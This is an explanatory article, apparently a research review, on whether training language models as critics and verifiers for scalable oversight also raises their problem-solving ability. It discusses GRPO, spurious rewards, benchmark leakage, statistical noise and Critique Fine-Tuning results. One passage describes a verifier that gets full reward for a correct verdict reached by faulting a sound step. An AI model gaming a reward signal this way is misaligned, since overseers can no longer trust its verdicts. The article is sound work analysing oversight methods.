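# Does Training AI Models to Critique and Oversee Also Raise Their General Capabilities?

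## What oversight training is and how it could raise capability

Oversight training means training an AI model to evaluate outputs or conduct, which can involve criticising an answer, judging whether it is correct, finding the mistake in it, or reporting misbehaviour. AI safety researchers do this mainly so that people can supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer check unaided. These models are language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Because a single model can both write answers and comment on them, training it to find faults in solutions might also make it better at solving problems, and perhaps at tasks that have little to do with the solutions it practised on. This possibility matters to anyone who backs safety research in the hope of making AI easier to control without also making it more powerful.

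### Why people want AI critics

Developers have long trained assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training teaches the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works only as well as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones.

Often they can't. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, asked paid reviewers to find the faults in short programs that ChatGPT had written. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. They still caught fewer of the deliberately inserted bugs than a model did. The team, at OpenAI, also ran its critic, CriticGPT, over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked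 "flawless". Where the critic raised a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that far. (The two figures are not quite like for like, since the critic had picked out the first batch.)

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues framed it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. The problem is worse when agents act faster than a person can review, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), proposes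 rewarding two copies of a model for pointing out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. This remedy is still mostly a research programme, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production.

McAleese and colleagues write that scalable oversight seeks "not to improve the capability of the base model" but to help a human judge assess it. Whether training a critic also raises its capability is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the critic practises.

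### One problem, five tasks

Take a small problem. A coat costs 80 euros. The shop raises the price by 25%, then cuts the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? And take a flawed solution:

1. A quarter of 80 is 20, so the price rises to 100.
2. The cut is also a quarter, so it takes off 20.
3. 100 − 20 = 80, so the coat costs 80 euros.

Step 2 is wrong because the cut applies to 100, so it takes off 25 and the coat costs 75 euros. A trainer can turn this material into five different tasks.

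| Task | A good output | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | "75 euros" | The final answer matches the answer key |
| Write a critique | "Step 2 takes a quarter of the old price. The cut applies to 100, so it is 25." | People, or a reward model that predicts their ratings, score the comment highly |
| Give a verdict | "Incorrect" | The verdict matches a label, which comes from comparing the solution's answer with the key |
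| Name the first wrong step | "Step 2" | The step matches the one an annotator marked |
| Choose the better of two solutions | "B", where B reaches 75 | The choice matches the solution known to be better |

A model is a generator when it solves problems and a critic when it evaluates answers. A critic that gives verdicts or scores is a verifier, and one that chooses between answers is a judge. Error localization means identifying which step is wrong.

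A correct-or-incorrect verdict is much easier to guess than an answer such as 75, since a coin toss gets the verdict right half the time. A verifier can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a typical verifier prompt: the model is to go through each step, look for contradictions with the conditions of the problem, and end with a fixed phrase for "correct" or "incorrect". If the reward depends only on that phrase, a model that finds fault with a sound step 1 and concludes "incorrect" still gets the full reward when the real error is in a later step. Rating the critique itself prevents this, but requires a rater who can tell whether the critique is right. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors insert the bugs and record them, so that whoever ranked the critiques had a known error to look for.

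The surest way to judge whether this solution is correct is to work out that the coat costs 75 euros and compare, even though none of the four evaluating tasks requires the model to state the price. A model that learns to do this is practising problem solving. It might instead learn to check each step against the conditions of the problem, a habit it could carry into its own solutions. Or it might learn a cue, such as that untidy solutions are wrong more often, which would raise its score as a verifier without improving its problem solving.

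### Imitation and trial and error

Two training methods recur throughout this literature. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each next token of a supplied example output more probable. For the coat problem, the example might be a well-written critique. The model learns to imitate that critique, but the procedure doesn't test whether critiques the model writes itself are any good.

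In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model produces its own attempts, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, in which a correct output earned 10 points and any other output earned 0. The roughly 30,000 training prompts covered mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints, and a penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Developers usually run SFT before RLVR, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes.

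*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and each attempt receives an "advantage", based on its reward, that determines how strongly it counts in training.

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose the model tries the coat problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for each right attempt and 0.0625 for each wrong one, which add up to 1.5. Dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right attempt gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong attempt gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the two right attempts more probable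 and the six wrong ones less so. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If only one is right, its advantage is about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

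The formula doesn't depend on the task. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models both to solve maths problems and to judge their own solutions. To train judging, the model first answers a batch of problems, and a program labels each answer right or wrong. The researchers discard problems on which every answer was wrong, then balance the remaining answers so that half are right and half are wrong. The model then judges these answers and receives a reward for each verdict that matches the label.

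Two features of this set-up matter for capability. First, the advantage applies to every token of the attempt, as *DeepSeekMath* specifies, so a correct verdict reinforces all the reasoning that led to it, including any solving the model did. Second, the labels come from the same answer key that would have been used to reward solving, so a verifier trained this way indirectly gets the same information as a solver.

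### Three routes to more capability

Training a model to evaluate answers may also make it better at solving problems. In this direct transfer, the same weights that received the oversight training produce the better answers, without the help of a critic.

A critic can also improve a different model by supplying its training signal. McAleese and colleagues expected their critic to help raters catch more bugs, which would improve the ratings and, in turn, the assistant trained on them. They did not test whether better ratings improved the assistant, because that was too expensive, and they noted that it might not happen if the critic introduced consistent new biases into the labels. *DeepCritic* (2025) likewise presents critics as both a means of oversight and a way for generators to keep improving.

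Finally, a critic can work at run time, without changing any model's weights. The generator writes several answers, and the critic picks one or sends one back for revision. This helps when checking an answer is easier than producing one, a difference called the generation–verification gap. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents that revision works less well when the critic shares the generator's blind spots, and that self-criticism cannot supply facts the model lacks.

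The last two routes produce indirect gains, which are easily mistaken for direct transfer. A result from Chen and colleagues shows the difference. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 22.4% on a set of olympiad problems by majority vote over its own samples. Training on verdicts alone raised that score to 25.8%, which is direct transfer. Counting the trained model's verdicts in the vote raised it again to 27.2%, which is run-time selection. Before the training, adding verdicts had moved the score from 22.4% to 22.3%. The gains are small, and on another maths benchmark, Minerva, the verdicts added nothing. Still, reporting only the rise from 22.4% to 27.2% would attribute the whole gain to the model's solving ability, when part of it came from the voting procedure.

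The distinction matters in practice because a developer can remove the indirect gain by withholding a critic from the training of other models or switching it off at run time. Direct transfer stays in the overseer's weights, which makes it the harder problem for anyone trying to avoid a capabilities externality, a gain in general capability that safety research causes as a side effect.

### How far is "general"?

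"General capability" is best treated as a range of tests, ordered by how far they are from the training material. The nearest test is whether the model can solve the same problems whose solutions it practised judging. The next tests use new problems in the same field, then problems in another field that also requires reasoning, such as code or logic puzzles after training on mathematics. The furthest are broad tests of factual knowledge, instruction following, and agent work, in which the model carries out a task over many steps.

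A gain on tasks close to the training is weak evidence of a gain on more distant ones, even when the model is simply trained to solve problems. The RLVR stage in *Tulu 3* trained the smaller model on school maths, where its score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and on instruction following, where it rose from 81.1% to 82.4%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.7% to 68.2%, and its score on one standard coding test did not change. The average over the whole suite rose by 0.4 points, which taken alone would look like a slight general improvement.

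Training in one field can also fail to help another that seems closely related, or even make it worse. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), maths training raised a model's average score on puzzles from about 9% to between 21% and 24%, depending on the training set, but made its coding worse. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that maths, code and science benefit from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables mostly improve only when trained directly. It attributes this to maths, code and science being well represented in the text the model originally learned from, so that almost any reasoning practice helps the model use what it already knows about them.

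Transfer also depends on the training method. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that models trained only on maths tend to get worse at tasks that involve no reasoning, and that they decline more after SFT than after reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests maths-trained models on mathematics, coding, knowledge and planning, and general capabilities, still describes the extent of transfer as actively debated. All of this evidence comes from training models to solve problems. There is no obvious reason to expect training them to critique to transfer further, so a claim that it raises general capability needs test scores at each distance from the training task.

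### The 2022 starting point

Much of the later work on critics goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), also from OpenAI. To help human raters, they used SFT to train models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. Raters who were given the critiques found about 50% more flaws. When a summary was deliberately misleading, raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques, compared with 27% without them.

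The paper's more lasting contribution is a way to compare three abilities by the quality of the answers they produce. Generating (G) is the average quality of a single answer. For discriminating (D), the model writes two answers, scores each for whether it contains flaws, and keeps the one with the better score. For critiquing (C), the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges how serious each critique is, and the answer with the less serious critique is kept. If D is higher than C, the model can tell that an answer is poor but cannot give a reason that convinces a person, and oversight depends on that reason.

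Saunders and colleagues found that models were nearly always better at judging answers and at critiquing them than at generating them. Models judged better than they critiqued on summaries and a logic task. The reverse was true on addition and reading comprehension, where critiquing may have benefited because a person (or a stand-in program) checked each critique. On summaries, the gap between judging and critiquing did not shrink as models grew. Critiquing did improve with scale, and according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), it improved more than summary-writing did.

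Large models could also improve their summaries at run time by rewriting them, with or without first reading their own critique. Using a critique produced better rewrites than using none only when the model generated several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. But generating several rewrites without a critique and keeping the best one appeared to work at least as well.

The paper does not report whether learning to critique directly improved the models' answers. The final models were trained to answer and critique jointly, so that they could use their answering ability when critiquing. This left no final model trained without critiques for comparison. A comparison was possible for addition and the other artificial tasks, where the team first trained models on 100,000 worked answers alone, then trained a second round with 100,000 verdicts and 50,000 critiques added. The paper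 does not report whether the second-round models were any better at addition. Even if they were, the improvement might have come only from extra practice, since the second round had 250,000 examples and the first had 100,000.

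## Telling a real capability gain from an artefact

Extra practice is one of several things that can look like transfer from critiquing to solving. Suppose a team trains a model on critiques of maths solutions, and its score on a set of maths problems rises from 40% to 46%. Learning to find mistakes may have made the model a better solver, but the team would need further comparisons to rule out other explanations.

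| What may explain the higher score | Comparison that tests it | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the layout that the grading program expects | A format-only control, which rewards layout and ignores correctness | The control gains about as much |
| The model copied knowledge from a stronger model that wrote the critiques | SFT on the stronger model's solutions to the same problems | SFT on solutions gains about as much |
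| The model had more training | An equal-compute run on problem solving | That run gains about as much |
| Almost any training brings out an ability the model already had | Random or wrong rewards | The score rises anyway |
| The model saw the test questions in its original training text | Tests newer than the model | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| The model got better at catching its own mistakes | Half-finished solutions with a planted error | It recovers more often than the untrained model |

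The team hopes the score rose because the model catches its own mistakes. That explanation still needs its own test, because a higher score doesn't show how the model achieved it.

### Layout, borrowed knowledge and extra compute

Grading programs usually look for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a LaTeX box. If a model works out that a coat costs 75 euros but doesn't box the answer, the program marks it wrong. Any training that rewards boxed answers can therefore raise the score, even if the model solves no more problems. A format-only control measures this part of the gain. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a model trained to judge answers about images.

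Borrowed knowledge is mainly a problem for SFT, where the example critiques often come from a stronger model. A good critique of the coat solution contains the sentence "The cut applies to 100, so it is 25", which is most of a correct solution. A model that learns to imitate thousands of such critiques is also learning to imitate parts of its teacher's solutions. The control is to train another copy of the model on the teacher's own solutions to the same problems, using about the same amount of text. If the critiques still produce a larger gain, the teacher's knowledge of the problems can't be the whole explanation.

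It is hard to give two training runs equal compute. Chen and colleagues gave their solving and self-verifying runs the same number of steps (1,000), the same batch size and the same number of attempts per prompt. But the self-verifying run also had to generate the solutions it then judged, so the two runs did different amounts of sampling. A careful comparison would count all the tokens each run generates and trains on.

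Comparison with the untrained model shows how much learning to critique improved the model's problem-solving, which is the side effect that matters to someone worried about a capabilities externality. The equal-compute run shows whether critiquing improved it more than practising solving would have. A model that learned to critique might solve fewer problems than one that practised solving, and still solve far more than it did before.

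An experimenter can test for self-checking by giving the model the first two lines of the flawed coat solution, including the wrong cut of 20, and asking it to continue. A model that notices the error will still reach 75. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and their self-verifying model recovered more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve problems. However, a model can also pass by ignoring the supplied lines and solving the problem from scratch. Running the same problems with correct opening lines would distinguish better checking from better solving. A better checker's accuracy should fall less when the error is planted, while a better solver should improve on both versions.

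### Rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed how far a score can rise without a useful training signal. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, for 300 steps with Group Relative Policy Optimization, varying only the reward rule. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

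| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct answers. It is a cleaner control than the wrong answers, which may have carried some information. The researchers chose wrong answers that the model often gave, and many were close to the right ones.

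It is surprising that rewards assigned by coin toss can improve a model, because correct attempts are as likely to be penalised as rewarded and the advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far training can move a token's probability before the model makes new attempts, in this case to 20% above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, so clipping never limits its increase, whereas a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its ceiling at 0.024. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. With clipping switched off, they no longer gave a reliable improvement.

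Before training with spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the rest. After the training, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers. The researchers got much of the gain without training by making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

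Spurious rewards did little for other model families. Rewarding correct answers raised OLMo2-7B's score by 15.5 percentage points from 9.0%, and informative rewards raised Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by about 7. Neither model gained more than 0.4 points from random rewards or from rewards for wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose relative of the maths model, started at 41.6% and gained clearly from rewards for wrong answers as well as right ones. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that Qwen models can make large gains from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

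### Leaked test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) suspected that Qwen2.5 had been trained on the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and measured how often the models completed it word for word.

| Test (number of questions) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
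| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva (272) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions when given only part of each question. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, it correctly answered 2.0% of the truncated questions.

The results with spurious rewards follow the same pattern. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues measured gains of 10.2 points from both random and wrong rewards, compared with 15.3 from correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models they tested, all the rewards except the correct one changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

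Wu and colleagues tested the idea on questions that no model could have seen. They generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those that take five or ten steps to work out. Accurate rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The team concluded that leakage, not strong maths ability, explains the earlier gains. The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, because long arithmetic with many decimal places differs from competition maths in more than being new, and a model might have latent ability at one but not the other. The training differed too, since the team had to replace the usual right-or-wrong reward with partial credit for near misses.

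Later work supports that doubt. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to act as a learning signal. In their account, random rewards reinforce fewer wrong attempts in a stronger model because it makes fewer of them. Their experiments focused on MATH-500, however, so they are weaker evidence about clean tests. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on only two kinds of logic puzzle, which suggests that the effect depends on the combination of model and task.

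*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of an OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its original training, using synthetic arithmetic questions that had not leaked into the training data. One copy came from the end of the long first stage, which used mostly web text, and another from early in the next stage, which used more selective and task-focused data. In each of 16 runs, both copies trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the later copy had written the attempts, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later copy gained 13.7. Neither leaked questions nor the quality of the attempts can explain that difference, so something in the later copy must have made it easier to improve.

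In another experiment, the team replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Some runs brought out a large improvement even though the model had no questions to answer and the rewards held no information about the answers.

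*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, treats the cause as an open question but finds agreement that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful. For a study of oversight training, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. If random rewards can add 21 points on MATH-500, a gain of five or ten points from critiques on the same model and test is no evidence that the critiques taught the model anything. Most studies of transfer from oversight training use Qwen2.5 models, and so do the self-verification experiments of Chen and colleagues, for all three of their models.

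It is partly reassuring that Chen and colleagues started from "Instruct" models, which are already trained to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues found that their rewards, including spurious ones, added little to the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But that is only one model, and it is not one of the three that Chen and colleagues used. Training the model actually in use with random rewards would give better evidence and require only one more training run.

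Latent ability also makes it harder to judge whether oversight training has a capabilities externality. A model that solves more problems after training is more useful, whether the training taught it something new or only brought out an ability it already had. But if the developer's ordinary training would have brought out the same ability, the oversight training adds no capability that the developer wouldn't otherwise have had.

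### How large must a gain be?

Newer tests reduce the problem of leakage, but many of them are small. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 1/30, or 3.3 points. If the 30 questions are a sample of all the questions the examiners might have set, the standard error of the score (roughly, its typical distance from the score on all possible questions) is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

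where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 23 of 30 right scores 77%, so its standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/30) ≈ 0.077, or 7.7 points. The usual 95% range covers about two standard errors either way, from about 62% to 92%.

The uncertainty is larger when comparing two models. If both score around 77% on a 30-question test and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 7.7 × √2 ≈ 10.9 points, so a lead of less than about 21 points could be chance. Using the same questions for both models helps, because they tend to fail on the same ones, but a lead of one or two questions still means little. On MATH-500 the standard error at 77% is only 1.9 points, but the tests large enough to show a small gain are often ones that Qwen2.5 was trained on.

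Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a different score each time it is tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on the smallest tests. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) calls comparisons based on a single run of AIME 2025 questionable, and notes that even two sets of five runs can give different results. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but not the chance effect of which 30 questions the examiners chose for AIME.

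Retesting a trained model can't show how much of its gain came from luck in the training run. Two runs with identical data and settings can produce very different results if they use different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training. When Mao and colleagues trained the later OLMo-2 copy on attempts from the earlier one, the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A team that did only that run would have reported a gain of 66.5 points.

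*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change it tested to the data or training recipe. It estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per condition, and that detecting an effect half that size (3.2 points) would take about 40. These figures come from one large model and one kind of fine-tuning, so they don't carry over exactly to other settings, but they suggest that a three-point gain from a single run is weak evidence of a real improvement.

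### Points, percentages and the untrained model

Papers report gains in either absolute or relative terms, and when a gain is written with a percent sign, it can be unclear which is meant. If critique training raises a model's score from 20% to 25%, the absolute gain is 5 percentage points and the relative gain is 25%, since 5 is a quarter of 20. If another model goes from 80% to 85%, the absolute gain is again 5 points, but the relative gain is only about 6%. A low starting score makes any relative gain look larger, including one caused by noise. On a 30-question test, getting one more question right, from three to four, is a relative gain of 33%.

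The gain from either kind of practice can't be worked out without the untrained model's score. Suppose a paper reports 38% for a model that practised critiquing and 36% for one that practised solving. Both kinds of practice helped if the untrained model scored 30%, but if it scored 40%, both did harm and critiquing did less. The main results table in the self-verification study by Chen and colleagues has no row for the untrained model.

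The measured gain also depends on how the experimenters prompt the untrained model. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 when the question came in the official chat template, a fixed dialogue layout that the base model had not been trained to use. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the level it had already reached without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the coin-toss result, reported that an irrelevant prompt, with no training, raised the same model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, close to the 21.4 points gained by training on random rewards. A fair table therefore shows the untrained model's score both with the prompt used for the trained model and with the best prompt the experimenters can find.

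### Seven questions for any claimed gain

1. Does the untrained model appear in the table, both with the same prompt as the trained model and with its own best prompt?
2. On this same model, do format-only, random and wrong rewards gain clearly less than the oversight training?
3. If a stronger model wrote the training text, does SFT on that model's solutions gain less?
4. How does the result compare with an equal-compute run on problem solving?
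5. Does the gain hold on tests newer than the model, and in a second model family?
6. In percentage points, is the gain larger than chance would produce, given the number of questions and the spread between several training runs?
7. If the paper credits better self-checking, does the model recover from planted errors more often, beyond any general improvement in solving?

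## Learning to critique by imitating written critiques

The simplest form of oversight training is SFT on critiques written by a stronger model. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) weren't trying to build an overseer, but in *Critique Fine-Tuning* they found that models trained this way solved more maths problems than models trained on solutions. The trained model answers test questions with no critique at run time, so any gain over the untrained model is direct transfer.

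### How Critique Fine-Tuning works

The questions came from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites, about 65% of it mathematics. Each question came with an answer that other language models had extracted and tidied up, without anyone checking it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a question x and its unchecked answer y.
2. Ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to explain briefly whether y is correct and to end with "right" or "wrong". Call this critique c.
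3. Use SFT to maximise log P(c | x, y), the log-probability of the critique given the question and answer.
4. Test the model on new questions, with no answer to critique.

GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct. Training made one pass through 50,000 examples in batches of 512, for only about 98 weight updates. It took about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

The researchers started from three base models (not yet trained to follow instructions) with about 7 billion parameters each. For comparison, they ran SFT on 50,000 WebInstruct answers of three kinds. The scores below are percentages averaged over six maths tests.

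| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| SFT on unchecked answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| SFT on answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Critiques beat the best of the other three by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points, which the paper rounds to 4–10 points.

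For the two Qwen models, the gain over the untrained model is weak evidence that critique training works. Training on critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH by 24.8 points, but training with random rewards had raised the same model's score nearly as much on a sample of the same problems. The comparison with other kinds of SFT is more informative. None of the six tests is newer than Qwen2.5, so their questions could have leaked into its training data, but Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of leakage for Minerva, where critiques had their largest lead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 42.3% on Minerva after training on critiques and 25.7% after training on GPT-4o's answers. Minerva has 272 questions, so the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, and the choice of questions can't explain a lead of 16.6.

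The evidence is weaker outside the Qwen family. On Minerva, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored only 0.4 points higher when trained on critiques than with the best alternative. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so chance could explain part of critique training's smaller overall lead on this model.

### Does the student copy its teacher?

Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's own answers controls for knowledge borrowed from GPT-4o. It improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 12.6 points, compared with 19.3 points for training on critiques, so about two thirds of the gain is available without any critiquing.

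The remaining third may not come from learning to critique. A teacher that sees a flawed answer can explain why a tempting step fails, which a clean solution usually leaves out. The control makes it unlikely that the student gained only by copying solutions, but the student may still have gained by copying GPT-4o's knowledge of mistakes.

SFT on answers may also have harmed the model in a way that training on critiques did not. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 85.4% to 77.4%. GPT-4o is good at school maths, so poor training answers are an unlikely cause. A format mismatch is more plausible, because GPT-4o's answers ended with "Answer:" while the test prompt asked for a boxed answer. The paper has no format-only control that would settle this.

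Several variations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B narrow the possibilities:

| Training on WebInstruct | Average on six tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o's critiques, short ones only | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini's critiques | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |

The short critiques were about as long as the SFT answers, so extra text isn't the main explanation for the gains. The source of the criticised answers hardly mattered, but the choice of teacher model to write the critiques did. Training on GPT-4o-mini's critiques scored 11.6 points above SFT on the answers GPT-4o judged correct, which Wang, Yue and Chen present as a large success, but only 1.6 points above SFT on GPT-4o's own answers. Still, a weaker teacher's critiques worked about as well as a stronger teacher's solutions, which is hard to explain by copying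 alone. Wang, Yue and Chen don't compare this result with SFT on GPT-4o-mini's own answers.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it trains models on their own critiques instead of a teacher's. The models criticised their own solutions, and SFT used only the critiques that agreed with the answer key. The control was SFT on the same number of the model's own correct solutions. The models were versions of Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length before answering. The scores are averages over three maths tests and one science test.

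| Parameters | Untrained | Own solutions | Own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| 7 billion | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| 14 billion | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

Training on critiques beat training on solutions at every model size, even without a stronger model to copy from. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.2% on AIME 2024 whether it trained on its own critiques or on DeepSeek-R1's. But the lead over solutions is now only 0.8 to 2.6 points, and some of it may not come from critiquing. The best mixture had two critiques that corrected a wrong answer for each one that confirmed a right answer. Those corrections contain good solutions to problems the model had just failed, so they may have given it harder practice than its own correct solutions did.

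### 600 critiques of one problem

If critiques worked mainly by teaching mathematics, a model should need critiques of many problems. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained models on critiques of only one problem, which asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Ten open models wrote ten solutions each, and seven stronger models criticised every solution. The team kept 600 of the 700 critiques and compared training on them with training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem. The scores are averages over six maths tests, five of which were also used in the earlier study.

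| Model | Untrained | SFT on 600 solutions | SFT on 600 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 21.7 |

A single problem about wind can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of this gain must come from bringing out ability the model already had. As with spurious rewards, the gains were large for Qwen and small for Llama. Part of the gain depends on how one measures the untrained model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* had put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 32.2% on the same six tests, and using that baseline cuts the gain from 14.9 points to 10.0. On AIME 2025, the only one of the six tests newer than these models, the gain was 3.8 points, or about one question.

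SFT on 600 solutions is a weak control here, because it left all four models worse than they started. The critiques also included correct solutions, because the teachers were prompted to supply one, with the answer in a box, whenever they found a mistake. Some of the training was therefore ordinary practice at solving problems and formatting answers.

The paper's example critique is wrong. It accepts an answer of 12 miles per hour, but the correct wind speed is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. In checking the answer, it miscalculates 1,728 × 4 / 256 as 32 instead of 27. In the earlier study, Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%. Training on critiques evidently still works when a fair number of them are bad.

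The same team tried three logic tasks, again with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on critiques of one problem about calculating with times raised the model's score on interpreting ambiguous sentences from 5.0% to 28.3%. Training on critiques of a problem from the ambiguous-sentence task itself raised it only to 24.2%. This result is easier to explain if the model is learning to reason step by step and state an answer that the grader can read than if it is learning how to do the task. With a starting score of 5%, the model had plenty of room to improve in these general ways.

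### Does it matter what the critique says?

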